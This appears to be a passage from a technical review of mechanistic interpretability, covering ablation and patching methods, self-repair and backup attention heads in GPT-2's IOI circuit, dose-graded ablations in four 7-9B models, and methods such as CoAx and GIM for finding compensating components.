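Ablating everything outside a circuit can also make the task easier. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both the right name and the wrong one. Wang and colleagues had tried this change only on the full model. If the circuit simply rules out repeated names, it should fail on these sentences.

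| Mentions of the right name | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit hardly got worse when the full model did, and Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second mention of the wrong name, "John", so the test replaces their input from every other token with an average. These heads then point only to "John", and the S-inhibition heads always turn attention away from that name. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between "John" and the second "Mary".

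Only one name repeats in the original sentences, so this artificial help does not show up there. Researchers therefore could not tell from the faithfulness of 0.895 that part of the circuit's success depended on the test. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed sentences, they found the same heads as in the published circuit, but with extra connections from the additional name tokens.

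### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

The measurements so far damage a normal, or clean, run. A researcher can also run the model on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer, then restore one component to its clean output. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that corrupting tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring tests whether it is sufficient, and that neither result implies the other.

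To see why, suppose two components, A and B, feed a third that acts as a logic gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both work, an OR gate outputs 1 if either works, and an ADDER gate adds 1 for each that works.

| Gate | Output with both, one or neither working | Loss from corrupting A alone | Gain from restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

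Corrupting components one at a time, each in a fresh run, misses both parts of an OR gate, and restoring them the same way misses both parts of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues use this difference to classify connections. Connections found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. This works only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. If one circuit is much larger, its extra ADDER connections are misclassified.

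They checked the gate labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, which fits a chain of steps that all have to work.

Combining the searches gave more complete circuits, meaning that removing them from the model did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by corrupting alone. But the combined circuits were no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better than existing ones.

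Restoring a late component's clean output can bring back the whole answer, because that output already reflects everything before it. The result shows that the component is enough to recover the answer, but we learn little from it about the earlier steps.

A successful repair also doesn't show what information a component carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads that are necessary for Qwen2.5-7B to add and subtract clock times. After ablation, restoring the leading head's output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control patch from a prompt with the same computation raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying broad context, and there was no sign that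 it carried a specific instruction to add.

The OR gate is also an imperfect model of a backup head. In a true OR gate, both parts are active in the clean run, so restoring either one helps. The backup in the invented example outputs nothing in that run, so restoring its output adds nothing and corrupting it removes nothing. Both searches would therefore miss the backup. A researcher has to remove the name mover first to find it.

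### Interactions inside a patching effect

The two directions can also give different sizes for the same head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, split this difference out as a separate term. Four runs are enough to calculate it. In the invented example, assume that the corrupted prompt gives the backup no name to copy:

| Run | Name mover | Suppressor | Backup | Logit difference |
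|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clean, name mover corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, name mover restored | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Corrupting the head costs 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and restoring it gains 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The general relation is:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

Here the interaction is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is the backup's contribution. In the paper's terms, corrupting measures the natural indirect effect, restoring measures the pure indirect effect, and the interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

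The suppressor does not add to the interaction, because it subtracts the same fraction of the name mover's signal in both settings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero whenever everything downstream responds in a straight line. In general it is limited by three quantities:

|interaction| ≤ change in the head's output × change in the rest of the stream × greatest curvature downstream

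The two changes are the distances between the clean and corrupted values, and curvature measures how far the downstream response departs from a straight line. In this simple case, the interaction separates takeover from anti-erasure, which Rushing and Nanda's self-repair formula cannot do. The separation is less clear in a real model, because head 10.7 can suppress "Mary" only if "Mary" is in the prompt, so it too would respond differently in the two settings. The final normalization is also nonlinear.

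Interactions were large on IOI. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, with the three-name sentences as the corrupted versions. Restoring name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281, and the head ranked 12th by this measure. Four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th when restored, but between 15th and 128th when corrupted.

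Ranking heads by restoration caused the opposite problem. Only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads made the top 26, whereas all nine did when heads were ranked by corruption. These heads signal that a name repeats, which doesn't help in a sentence where no name repeats.

The size of the disagreement depends on the corrupted prompt. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The two methods agree more when the prompts are similar, but partly because there is less to measure. With swapped names, all four induction heads would drop out of the top 26 even when ranked by corrupting. Tests on compiled models can also hide the problem, since 99 of 129 Tracr programs had practically no interaction.

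Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as a warning that a head's measured importance depends on the prompt and on other heads, and they do not recommend removing it. But a negative value does not show which heads depend on others. Three of the four backups with negative interactions had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Head 10.2 had a small interaction of −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone.

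Adding up the effects of single heads can therefore badly mispredict the effect of removing a group. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit was intact, but shifted it toward the wrong name by about 1.08 once the circuit was ablated.

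## Removing a signal by degrees in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters

An ordinary ablation compares a model with a component working normally to the same model without it. If a later component contributes more after the removal, we can't tell whether it switched on because of the damage or was already responding to the signal that was removed. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed a signal in steps and measured how later parts of the model responded at each step. They argue that ablation releases an opposition already present in the undamaged model, and that this release follows a simple rule. Rushing and Nanda, by contrast, had found self-repair too noisy for a single explanation.

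### Judging whether a statement is true

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of four models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt gives a short statement and asks whether it is true or false. The true statements come from Known-Facts, the file that may also have supplied the Chinchilla prompts. Ahmad and colleagues made a false version of each by changing only the last part, such as by replacing "baseball" with "football" in a statement about Honus Wagner's sport. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.

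They scored the answer by a verdict margin, measured at the last token of the prompt. The margin is the average logit of the tokens for the right answer (such as "true", "True" and "TRUE") minus the average for the wrong answer.

They chose which parts of the model to study from the weights alone. Each neuron writes along a fixed direction in the residual stream, and multiplying that direction by the unembedding shows which tokens it raises and lowers. They selected directions whose most affected tokens include words for truth or falsity in any language. One neuron in Qwen, for example, mostly lowers "fake" and its Chinese equivalent. Most of these directions belong to single neurons, and the rest are parts of the output of attention heads or MLP layers.

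They then swapped each direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt. One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models carried much of the verdict. They call these neurons the core. The margins below add together the results for true and false statements:

| Model | Neurons in the core | Normal margin | Margin with the core swapped | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
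| Gemma | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

These shares overstate the core's contribution because the swap also adds a signal for the wrong answer. If the margin changes in proportion to the signal, only removing the original signal would reduce the margin by a little over a quarter, about half as much as the swap does.

### The dose of an ablation

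The experiment needs a scale for how much of the core's signal is left. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. Then:

m = (a + a′) / 2

Δ = a′ − a

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

The midpoint m is what the two prompts share, and Δ is the difference between them. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of λ(v). A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 sets the neuron to its value from the partner prompt, which fully inverts the signal.

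Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m is 2.5 and, for the true statement, Δ is −3. For the false statement Δ is +3, so the same value of v gives the opposite dose:

| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Zero ablation overshoots full inversion of the neuron's signal on the true statement and makes the signal stronger than normal on the false one. The method is meant to remove the neuron's contribution, but it would remove the signal only if the midpoint were zero.

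Mean ablation comes closer on average, with an average dose of about 0 if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements. But single pairs can be far off, because the formula divides by the pair's own difference. With a reference average of 3, the dose is +0.33 on the true statement in the example above, but −4 for a pair with activations of 4 and 3.6. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

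With resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the replacement activation. For a prompt containing a true statement, a replacement from another true statement in the same task gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, while one from a false statement gives a dose near −1. If the replacement comes from unrelated text, where a specialized neuron may be close to zero, the result resembles zero ablation with some added noise.

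This may partly explain the scatter Rushing and Nanda saw from token to token. Even if a later component responds steadily to a signal, its response will look erratic when the doses are random. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text, where most prompts have no natural partner from which to calculate a dose.

### Measuring a later direction at each dose

The main experiment uses one intervention inside another. For each later direction and each dose λ, it goes as follows:

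1. Run the partner prompt with the core at the mirror-image value, equally far from the midpoint on the other side. Store the later direction's activation.
2. Run the original prompt with the core at dose λ and record the verdict margin.
3. Run the original prompt again at the same dose, but give the later direction the activation stored in step 1.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 2. The difference is E(λ), the later direction's contribution at that dose.

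If the margin falls from 3.0 to 2.6 in step 3, the direction was supporting the right answer and E is +0.4. If it rises to 3.4, the direction was opposing the right answer and E is −0.4. Both runs of the original prompt use the same dose, so the damage to the core cancels out. The parts of the model after the later direction can still respond, so E measures a total effect and does not rely on the logit lens.

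At a dose of 0, the core has the same activation on both prompts. If the later direction still helps distinguish them, the signal must have reached it by another route.

### A nearly straight line

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of most later directions follows a straight line between doses of +1 and −1:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core's signal is gone, and the slope γ is how strongly that contribution responds to the signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, since its contribution rises as the signal is removed. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and so contributes less as the signal is removed.

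The table shows one counterweight from each model on true statements, in logits. The middle column comes from the fitted line and the columns on either side of it are measurements:

| Neuron (layer.number) | Normal run | Signal removed | Signal inverted | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 23.8972 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 38.7088 | −1.42 | −0.33 | +0.47 | −0.73 |
| Qwen 27.13033 | −2.86 | −1.78 | −0.50 | −1.16 |
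| Mistral 31.8773 | −0.77 | −0.40 | +0.02 | −0.40 |

Removing the signal leaves all four neurons opposing the right answer, but less than before, which is anti-erasure. Inverting the signal makes the neurons in Llama and Gemma support the right answer. They don't have to take over the core's function to do this, because a neuron that always subtracts part of the core's signal will help the right answer whenever that signal points to the wrong one.

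An ordinary ablation would not produce this last change, because it gives the core the same value on true and false statements. Under the linear rule, doing so can remove a counterweight's opposition but cannot reverse it.

The core could reach 81 of the chosen directions, because these came after at least one core neuron. Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Llama had 18 counterweights and no relays, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and eight relays. These proportions may not hold for other directions, because the study included only those with a legible connection to truth or falsity.

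The researchers fitted each line using only the doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements. This fit required separate constants for true and false statements. With a single constant, the predictions for Mistral were less accurate than using each direction's average.

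The straight line fit well at these doses, but that doesn't show that the relationship is exactly linear. The half doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict fairly well, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The curvature was small, though, and allowing for it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. The line did worse for Mistral neuron 31.13669, where it predicted the results at the new doses no better than the neuron's average did, even though that neuron had the model's second-largest slope.

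The response flattens past full inversion, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines there. This limits the rule's use in forecasting real ablations. In the invented example, zero ablation gave a dose of −1.67, which is outside the range where the line holds.

The final normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. It rescales every contribution by the same positive factor, so it cannot turn opposition into support. Instruction tuning does not explain the response either, since the counterweights they compared responded the same way in the original pretrained models.

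The size of the response differed greatly between models. With the signal fully inverted, swapping the one Gemma neuron in the table removed 31% of the remaining margin on true statements, while the same test in Llama removed 1.7%. In Qwen it raised the margin from 1.12 to 1.50, because the neuron tested there was still opposing the right answer.

The effects of the core neurons were also not additive. In Mistral, inverting both core neurons produced a larger average response than the sum of the responses to inverting each one alone. In Gemma, the combined response was slightly smaller than the sum. A direction's responses to each neuron separately would therefore not be enough to predict its response to both.

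### What the weights predict

A later component can respond directly to the core only if it reads from the part of the residual stream that the core writes to. Ahmad and colleagues measured this overlap from the weights alone. They took the absolute cosine similarity between the direction the core writes and the direction the later component reads, and expressed it in standard deviations above the average for 2,000 random components in the same layer.

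This alignment correlated with the size of γ, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across all 81 directions and between 0.55 and 0.82 within each model. A researcher could therefore predict reasonably well, before any ablation, which directions will respond most.

The list would not give the size of each response. Two Qwen neurons, 27.13033 and 27.4228, had almost the same alignment (18.7 and 18.3 standard deviations above average), but their slopes were −1.16 and −0.41. The alignment also does not show the sign of the slope, so it cannot distinguish counterweights from relays. It covers only what a component reads directly, so it misses a signal that reaches the component through a change in attention.

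A more basic problem is that alignment correlates with a direction's effect in the normal run (0.68 to 0.86) about as strongly as it does with the slope. The effect and the slope are linked because the contribution in the normal run is own + γ. When the researchers estimated the slopes without the normal run, their correlations with alignment ranged from 0.43 to 0.83. They conclude that the weights help predict the strength of the coupling but do not isolate the slope.

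### Name movers and their backups

All of this concerns one task, with the answer read at one token position, and directions chosen because the words they affect are easy to interpret. As a test on a task and components that others had chosen, Ahmad and colleagues applied the same idea to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They exchanged the two names to make 300 pairs of prompts, and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. The swap could reach ten of the circuit's heads, all in layers 10 and 11:

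| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Listed as a backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No reliable slope |
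| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No reliable slope |

(Head 11.6 is not one of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified.)

All seven heads that follow the rule are counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, is by far the strongest, with a slope seven times the next largest. The negative slope of head 10.0 fits the earlier finding that this name mover behaves somewhat like a backup to the two name movers in layer 9.

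The response of head 11.10 is curved because the head reads the name movers' signal largely after head 10.7 has changed it. When the researchers also swapped 10.7, the response of 11.10 became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. McDougall and colleagues had already found that 11.10 depends on 10.7 in this way.

The count of seven depends on how the test is set up. In this test, the replacement activation for each later head came from an undamaged run of the partner prompt. When the researchers took it from a dosed run instead, as in the true/false experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes, though the lines predicted new doses less well. When they left the normal run out of the fit, two of the ten lost their reliable slopes, and head 8.10, which the swap cannot affect, appeared to have one.

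### Switching on or easing off

Gong and colleagues describe the backups in GPT-2 small as dormant parts that ablation recruits. Ahmad and colleagues describe the same kind of response as the release of an existing opposing coupling. The two accounts predict different responses to partial damage. If ablation switches on a backup, a small reduction in the signal should cause little response until the loss reaches some threshold. If it releases an opposing coupling, the response should begin at once and grow in proportion to the loss.

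But a proportional response does not show that the component was opposing the answer beforehand. Consider three later components with invented contributions:

| Later component | Normal run (λ = +1) | Half the signal (λ = +½) | Signal removed (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor that eases off | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Backup that rises steadily | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

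The backup that switches on, the suppressor and the steady backup all gain 0.6 in an ordinary ablation, so recording only the change doesn't distinguish them. Removing half the signal separates the backup that switches on from the other two. The suppressor and the steady backup, which is a case of takeover, both have a slope of −0.6 and so count as counterweights. Only the normal run distinguishes them.

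In the fitted line for Mistral neuron 24.4907, own is 0.095 and γ is −0.093, so the neuron's contribution is close to zero in the normal run and about 0.095 once the signal is gone. The neuron was sensitive to the core before any damage, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, but it did not oppose the right answer. The IOI backups as a group did not oppose it either, because their combined direct effect was already +0.57 logits in the intact model and grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers.

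The half-dose measurements are therefore evidence against a sudden switch in most of the 68 directions, and the four neurons in the earlier table do reduce their existing opposition. But these results do not support the broader claim that compensation in general is a reduction in existing opposition.

The dose scale also misses one possible trigger, because it changes only what differs between the two prompts and always leaves the midpoint in place. Suppose a name mover leaves a mark showing that it has copied a name, as Rushing and Nanda suggested. If the mark is the same whichever name the head copies, exchanging the names will not remove it at any dose. Zero ablation would remove it, and might then activate backups that barely respond to the exchange. This could explain the weak slopes of heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the heads that most resemble name movers, but nobody has tested it.

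Separate evidence from Gupta and colleagues suggests that suppressors respond directly to the copied name, while backups need some wider change in the model's computation. In the Pythia models, the researchers stopped selected later heads from receiving the output of the heads that copy the right name, while every other component still received it. The suppressors then suppressed the right name less. The selected backup heads contributed about the same or slightly less, although the same heads contributed more after a full ablation.

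The amount that suppressors subtract in the normal run can also limit how much they repair. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41 before ablation, and ablating ten copying heads released 0.32 of that. In Pythia, the suppressing heads lowered it by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one, leaving much less to release. The normal run gives no such limit for backups. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups.

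Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may have almost no coupling to the core in the normal run and become active only after an ablation. They say that finding such a component would refute their account in that setting. The search would have to include components whose output can't be read as words, and ablations that remove the part of a signal that the two prompts share.

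## Removing components together to find hidden backups

If a component contributes nothing until others fail, ablating components one at a time will not find it. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation (CoAx) to find such components. The researcher chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates each remaining component twice, once with the primary set working and once with it removed. The likely backups are the components whose ablation has a much larger effect the second time.

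### The same ablation in two settings

Suppose A and B form an OR gate, so that either is enough to give the right answer a logit of 1, while a third part, N, does nothing. Ablating A or B alone costs nothing. With A as the primary set, the method gives:

| Part ablated | Loss with A working | Loss with A removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a real model an ablation changes the logit of every token, so the score needs a single number for the size of the whole change:

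CoAx score = E(effect with the primary set removed) − E(effect with the primary set working)

E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and then averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect E, and researchers can calculate it without knowing the right answer. But E measures only the size of a component's effect, so a high score doesn't show whether the component helps or hurts the right answer.

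### Interactions and their cost

The growth in B's effect comes from an interaction, which is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. For A and B it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For a set T of any size, the interaction is:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · effect(R)

The sum runs over every subset R of T, and effect(R) is the change in the logits from ablating all of R together. With two primary components, s and t, the effect of ablating a candidate u after both are gone is:

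effect of u alone + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

This holds because the joint effect of ablating any group is the sum of all the interactions within it. Subtracting the effect of ablating s and t from the effect of ablating s, t and u leaves only the terms that include u.

The three-way interaction can be the only nonzero term. If s, t and u can each produce the output alone, removing one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Only removing all three shows that u is a backup.

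CoAx measures the sum of all these terms with two runs per candidate and one for the primary set. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers, this takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the normal run. Testing each head with each name mover in turn would take 567 runs and still miss the three-way and higher terms. However, CoAx does not separate the terms, so it cannot show which name mover a backup compensates for, and interactions of opposite sign may cancel.

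### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements of the intact model cannot distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their example is essentially:

logit = q + (1 − q) · b

Here q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it is removed, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. An irrelevant part n also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the logit is 1 whatever b is. The backup and the irrelevant part therefore have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same ablation effect (zero), so any score based on these three measurements must be the same for both. When q is 0, the logit depends entirely on b.

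The proof doesn't cover other information about the intact model, such as weights or attention patterns. In GPT-2 small, the known backups gave the right name an average of 0.19 of their attention at the last position, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone picked out the backups slightly better than CoAx did. Unlike CoAx, though, this ranking requires a researcher to know already that attention to the name matters.

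### What takes over from the name movers

On the IOI task, zero-ablating the three name movers lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, although their own direct effect had been about 2.5:

| Heads | Direct effect, normal run | Direct effect, name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

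Gong and colleagues credit the backups with preserving the behavior, but the other heads made up slightly more of the loss. Much of that is probably anti-erasure by the two negative name movers, which belong to the group of 133. (The direct effects use each run's own normalization, so they also include any repair from that source.)

Ablating the eleven name mover and backup heads one at a time reduced the model's preference for the right name by amounts that add up to 0.67 logits. Ablating them together reduced it by 1.30 logits, 1.9 times as much. The model still preferred the right name by about 1.27 logits afterward, so other heads can also support the answer.

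The researchers also scaled down the name movers' output gradually. At reductions of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' output grew to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150 times its normal size. This growth is almost linear, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' description of a steady response better than it fits a backup that switches on at a threshold. The test is also useful because scaling toward zero removes the name movers' whole output, including any part that stays the same when the two names are exchanged. The average could still hide thresholds that occur at different points in individual heads.

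### An 11% loss here and 5% in the first report

The fall from 2.57 to 2.29 is a loss of 11%, about twice the percentage that Wang and colleagues first reported for the same three heads. Their methods differed in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement output | Average over three-name sentences | Zero |
| Sentence templates | 15 | 1 |
| Normal logit difference | 3.56 | 2.57 |
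| Loss | About 0.2 (5%) | 0.28 (11%) |

Part of the gap comes from dividing by a smaller starting value, since 0.28 would be only 8% of 3.56. The rest could come from the replacement, the template or both, but neither team varied them separately. The loss also varied within the later study. In the experiment that scaled down the name movers' output, removing it completely caused a loss of 0.23 logits, or about 9%. In both studies, most of the name movers' contribution came back, but neither percentage is a fixed property of the model.

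### Recovering the known backups

To test CoAx, Gong and colleagues checked how highly it ranked the eight known backups among the 141 heads. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tried two gradient methods, attribution patching and its variant with GradDrop, in the same two settings:

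| Measure of a head's effect | Name movers working | Name movers removed | Growth between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Comparing the two settings matters far more than the choice of measure. Measuring only the damaged model also picks up heads that were important all along, and subtracting each head's score in the intact model removes them. A ranking with a high AUC can still have errors at the top. Only four of the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest were known backups.

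The test is also somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their effect after the name movers were removed, which is close to what CoAx measures. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little, and three of them were known backups. CoAx recovered this list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

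To test whether any sufficiently damaging ablation would reveal the same backup heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these as the primary set, the AUC for the known backups fell to about 0.40. Using the documented S-inhibition heads gave 0.688. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, and a poor choice can make the method useless. An incomplete primary set does less harm, since removing a single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94.

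### Do these heads carry the repair?

A component's ablation effect can grow even if its output stays the same. Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7, for instance, cannot respond to the name movers, but losing these heads can still cost more when the name movers are gone. To test for an actual response, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze a group of eight heads at their normal outputs:

| Heads frozen | Further loss in logit difference | Known backups in the group |
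|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by CoAx | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by GradDrop | 1.36 | 0 |
| Top eight by ablation after removal only | 0.03 | 1 |
| Random eight | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The responses of the heads that CoAx selected help preserve the answer. But the test can't show that these heads are backups, because freezing a suppressor also causes a loss, and GradDrop's group had a larger effect even though it contained no known backups.

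They next asked whether adding the CoAx heads to an IOI circuit without backups would make it respond more like the full model:

incompleteness = |loss in the full model − loss in the circuit|

Both losses come from removing the name movers. Adding the CoAx heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 logits, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding random heads did not reduce it. Heads ranked only by ablation after the removal brought it down further, to 0.18, but just one of them was a known backup, so a circuit can match the size of the response with mostly different heads. The test also covers only one ablation, and the worst failures Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit came from removing mixtures of heads from several classes.

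### Ranking backups and predicting repair

If CoAx measured how much each head repairs, its ranking should match the losses from freezing heads one at a time. For a head u, the researchers defined repair as:

repair(u) = score with the primary set ablated − score with the primary set ablated and u frozen

They used four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads) with three kinds of prompt for each. The score was the logit difference for the first two sets and performance on repeated random tokens for the others. They calculated CoAx on one group of prompts and repair on another.

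The average rank correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. It was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate token heads. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, so the relationship is probably real, but it is far too weak to predict how much each head will repair.

The correlation may be low partly because most heads repair almost nothing, so their ranking is mostly noise. The two methods also measure different things. CoAx removes everything a head writes and counts changes to any token, while freezing removes only the head's response and counts only changes that affect the task.

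Predicting the effect of removing a whole group is also difficult. On each prompt, the researchers compared removing the name movers plus the eight CoAx heads with removing the name movers plus the eight known backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, not much closer than the 1.24 for random heads. CoAx is therefore best for producing a shortlist of heads, which a researcher must then ablate to measure the effect. Gong and colleagues also applied it to induction heads in eight other models, where no list of known backups exists.

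### Gradient corrections for self-repair

GradDrop addresses a different problem from CoAx, which helps explain GradDrop's AUC of 0.665 on the intact model. It blocks gradients but leaves the name movers working, so a fully dormant backup still has a gradient of zero. Kramár and colleagues also found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, because the cancellation it corrects for tends to be specific to one pair.

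Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a kind of compensation inside a single attention head. A head gives each earlier token a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. If one score falls, the other tokens receive more weight. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens carry the values 1, 1 and 0:

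| Scores ablated | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

This is an OR gate again, although no later component has to respond. The gradient misses it for a reason visible in the formula for score j:

gradient = sⱼ · Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here s is an attention weight and g is how much the output would change per unit of attention to that token. The first two tokens have the same g, so their difference is zero, and the third has almost no weight. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even though the first two tokens' scores together determine the output.

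Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), calculates this gradient with flatter weights. If the real weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the setting they used raises the third to about 0.07. The difference between the first and third tokens then contributes more, and the estimate for the first score becomes at least three times as large. GIM also holds the normalization divisor fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

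On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on one measure of how well the circuits perform, compared with 1.56 for the next best method tested on every task. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, it did about as well as an existing gradient method. The attention correction may not be the main reason for the gains. In a related test on input tokens, removing it usually made little difference, while removing either of GIM's other two parts often made the results much worse.

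Edin and colleagues point out that a joint estimate is appropriate when an intervention changes several interacting scores at once. If it changes only one, the softmax will compensate, so the joint estimate will exaggerate the result.

### Large joint effects without backups

Even in very small models, components that seem unimportant individually can be essential as a group. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked each model's 20 heads and MLP layers twice, once by gradient size and once by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten training runs.

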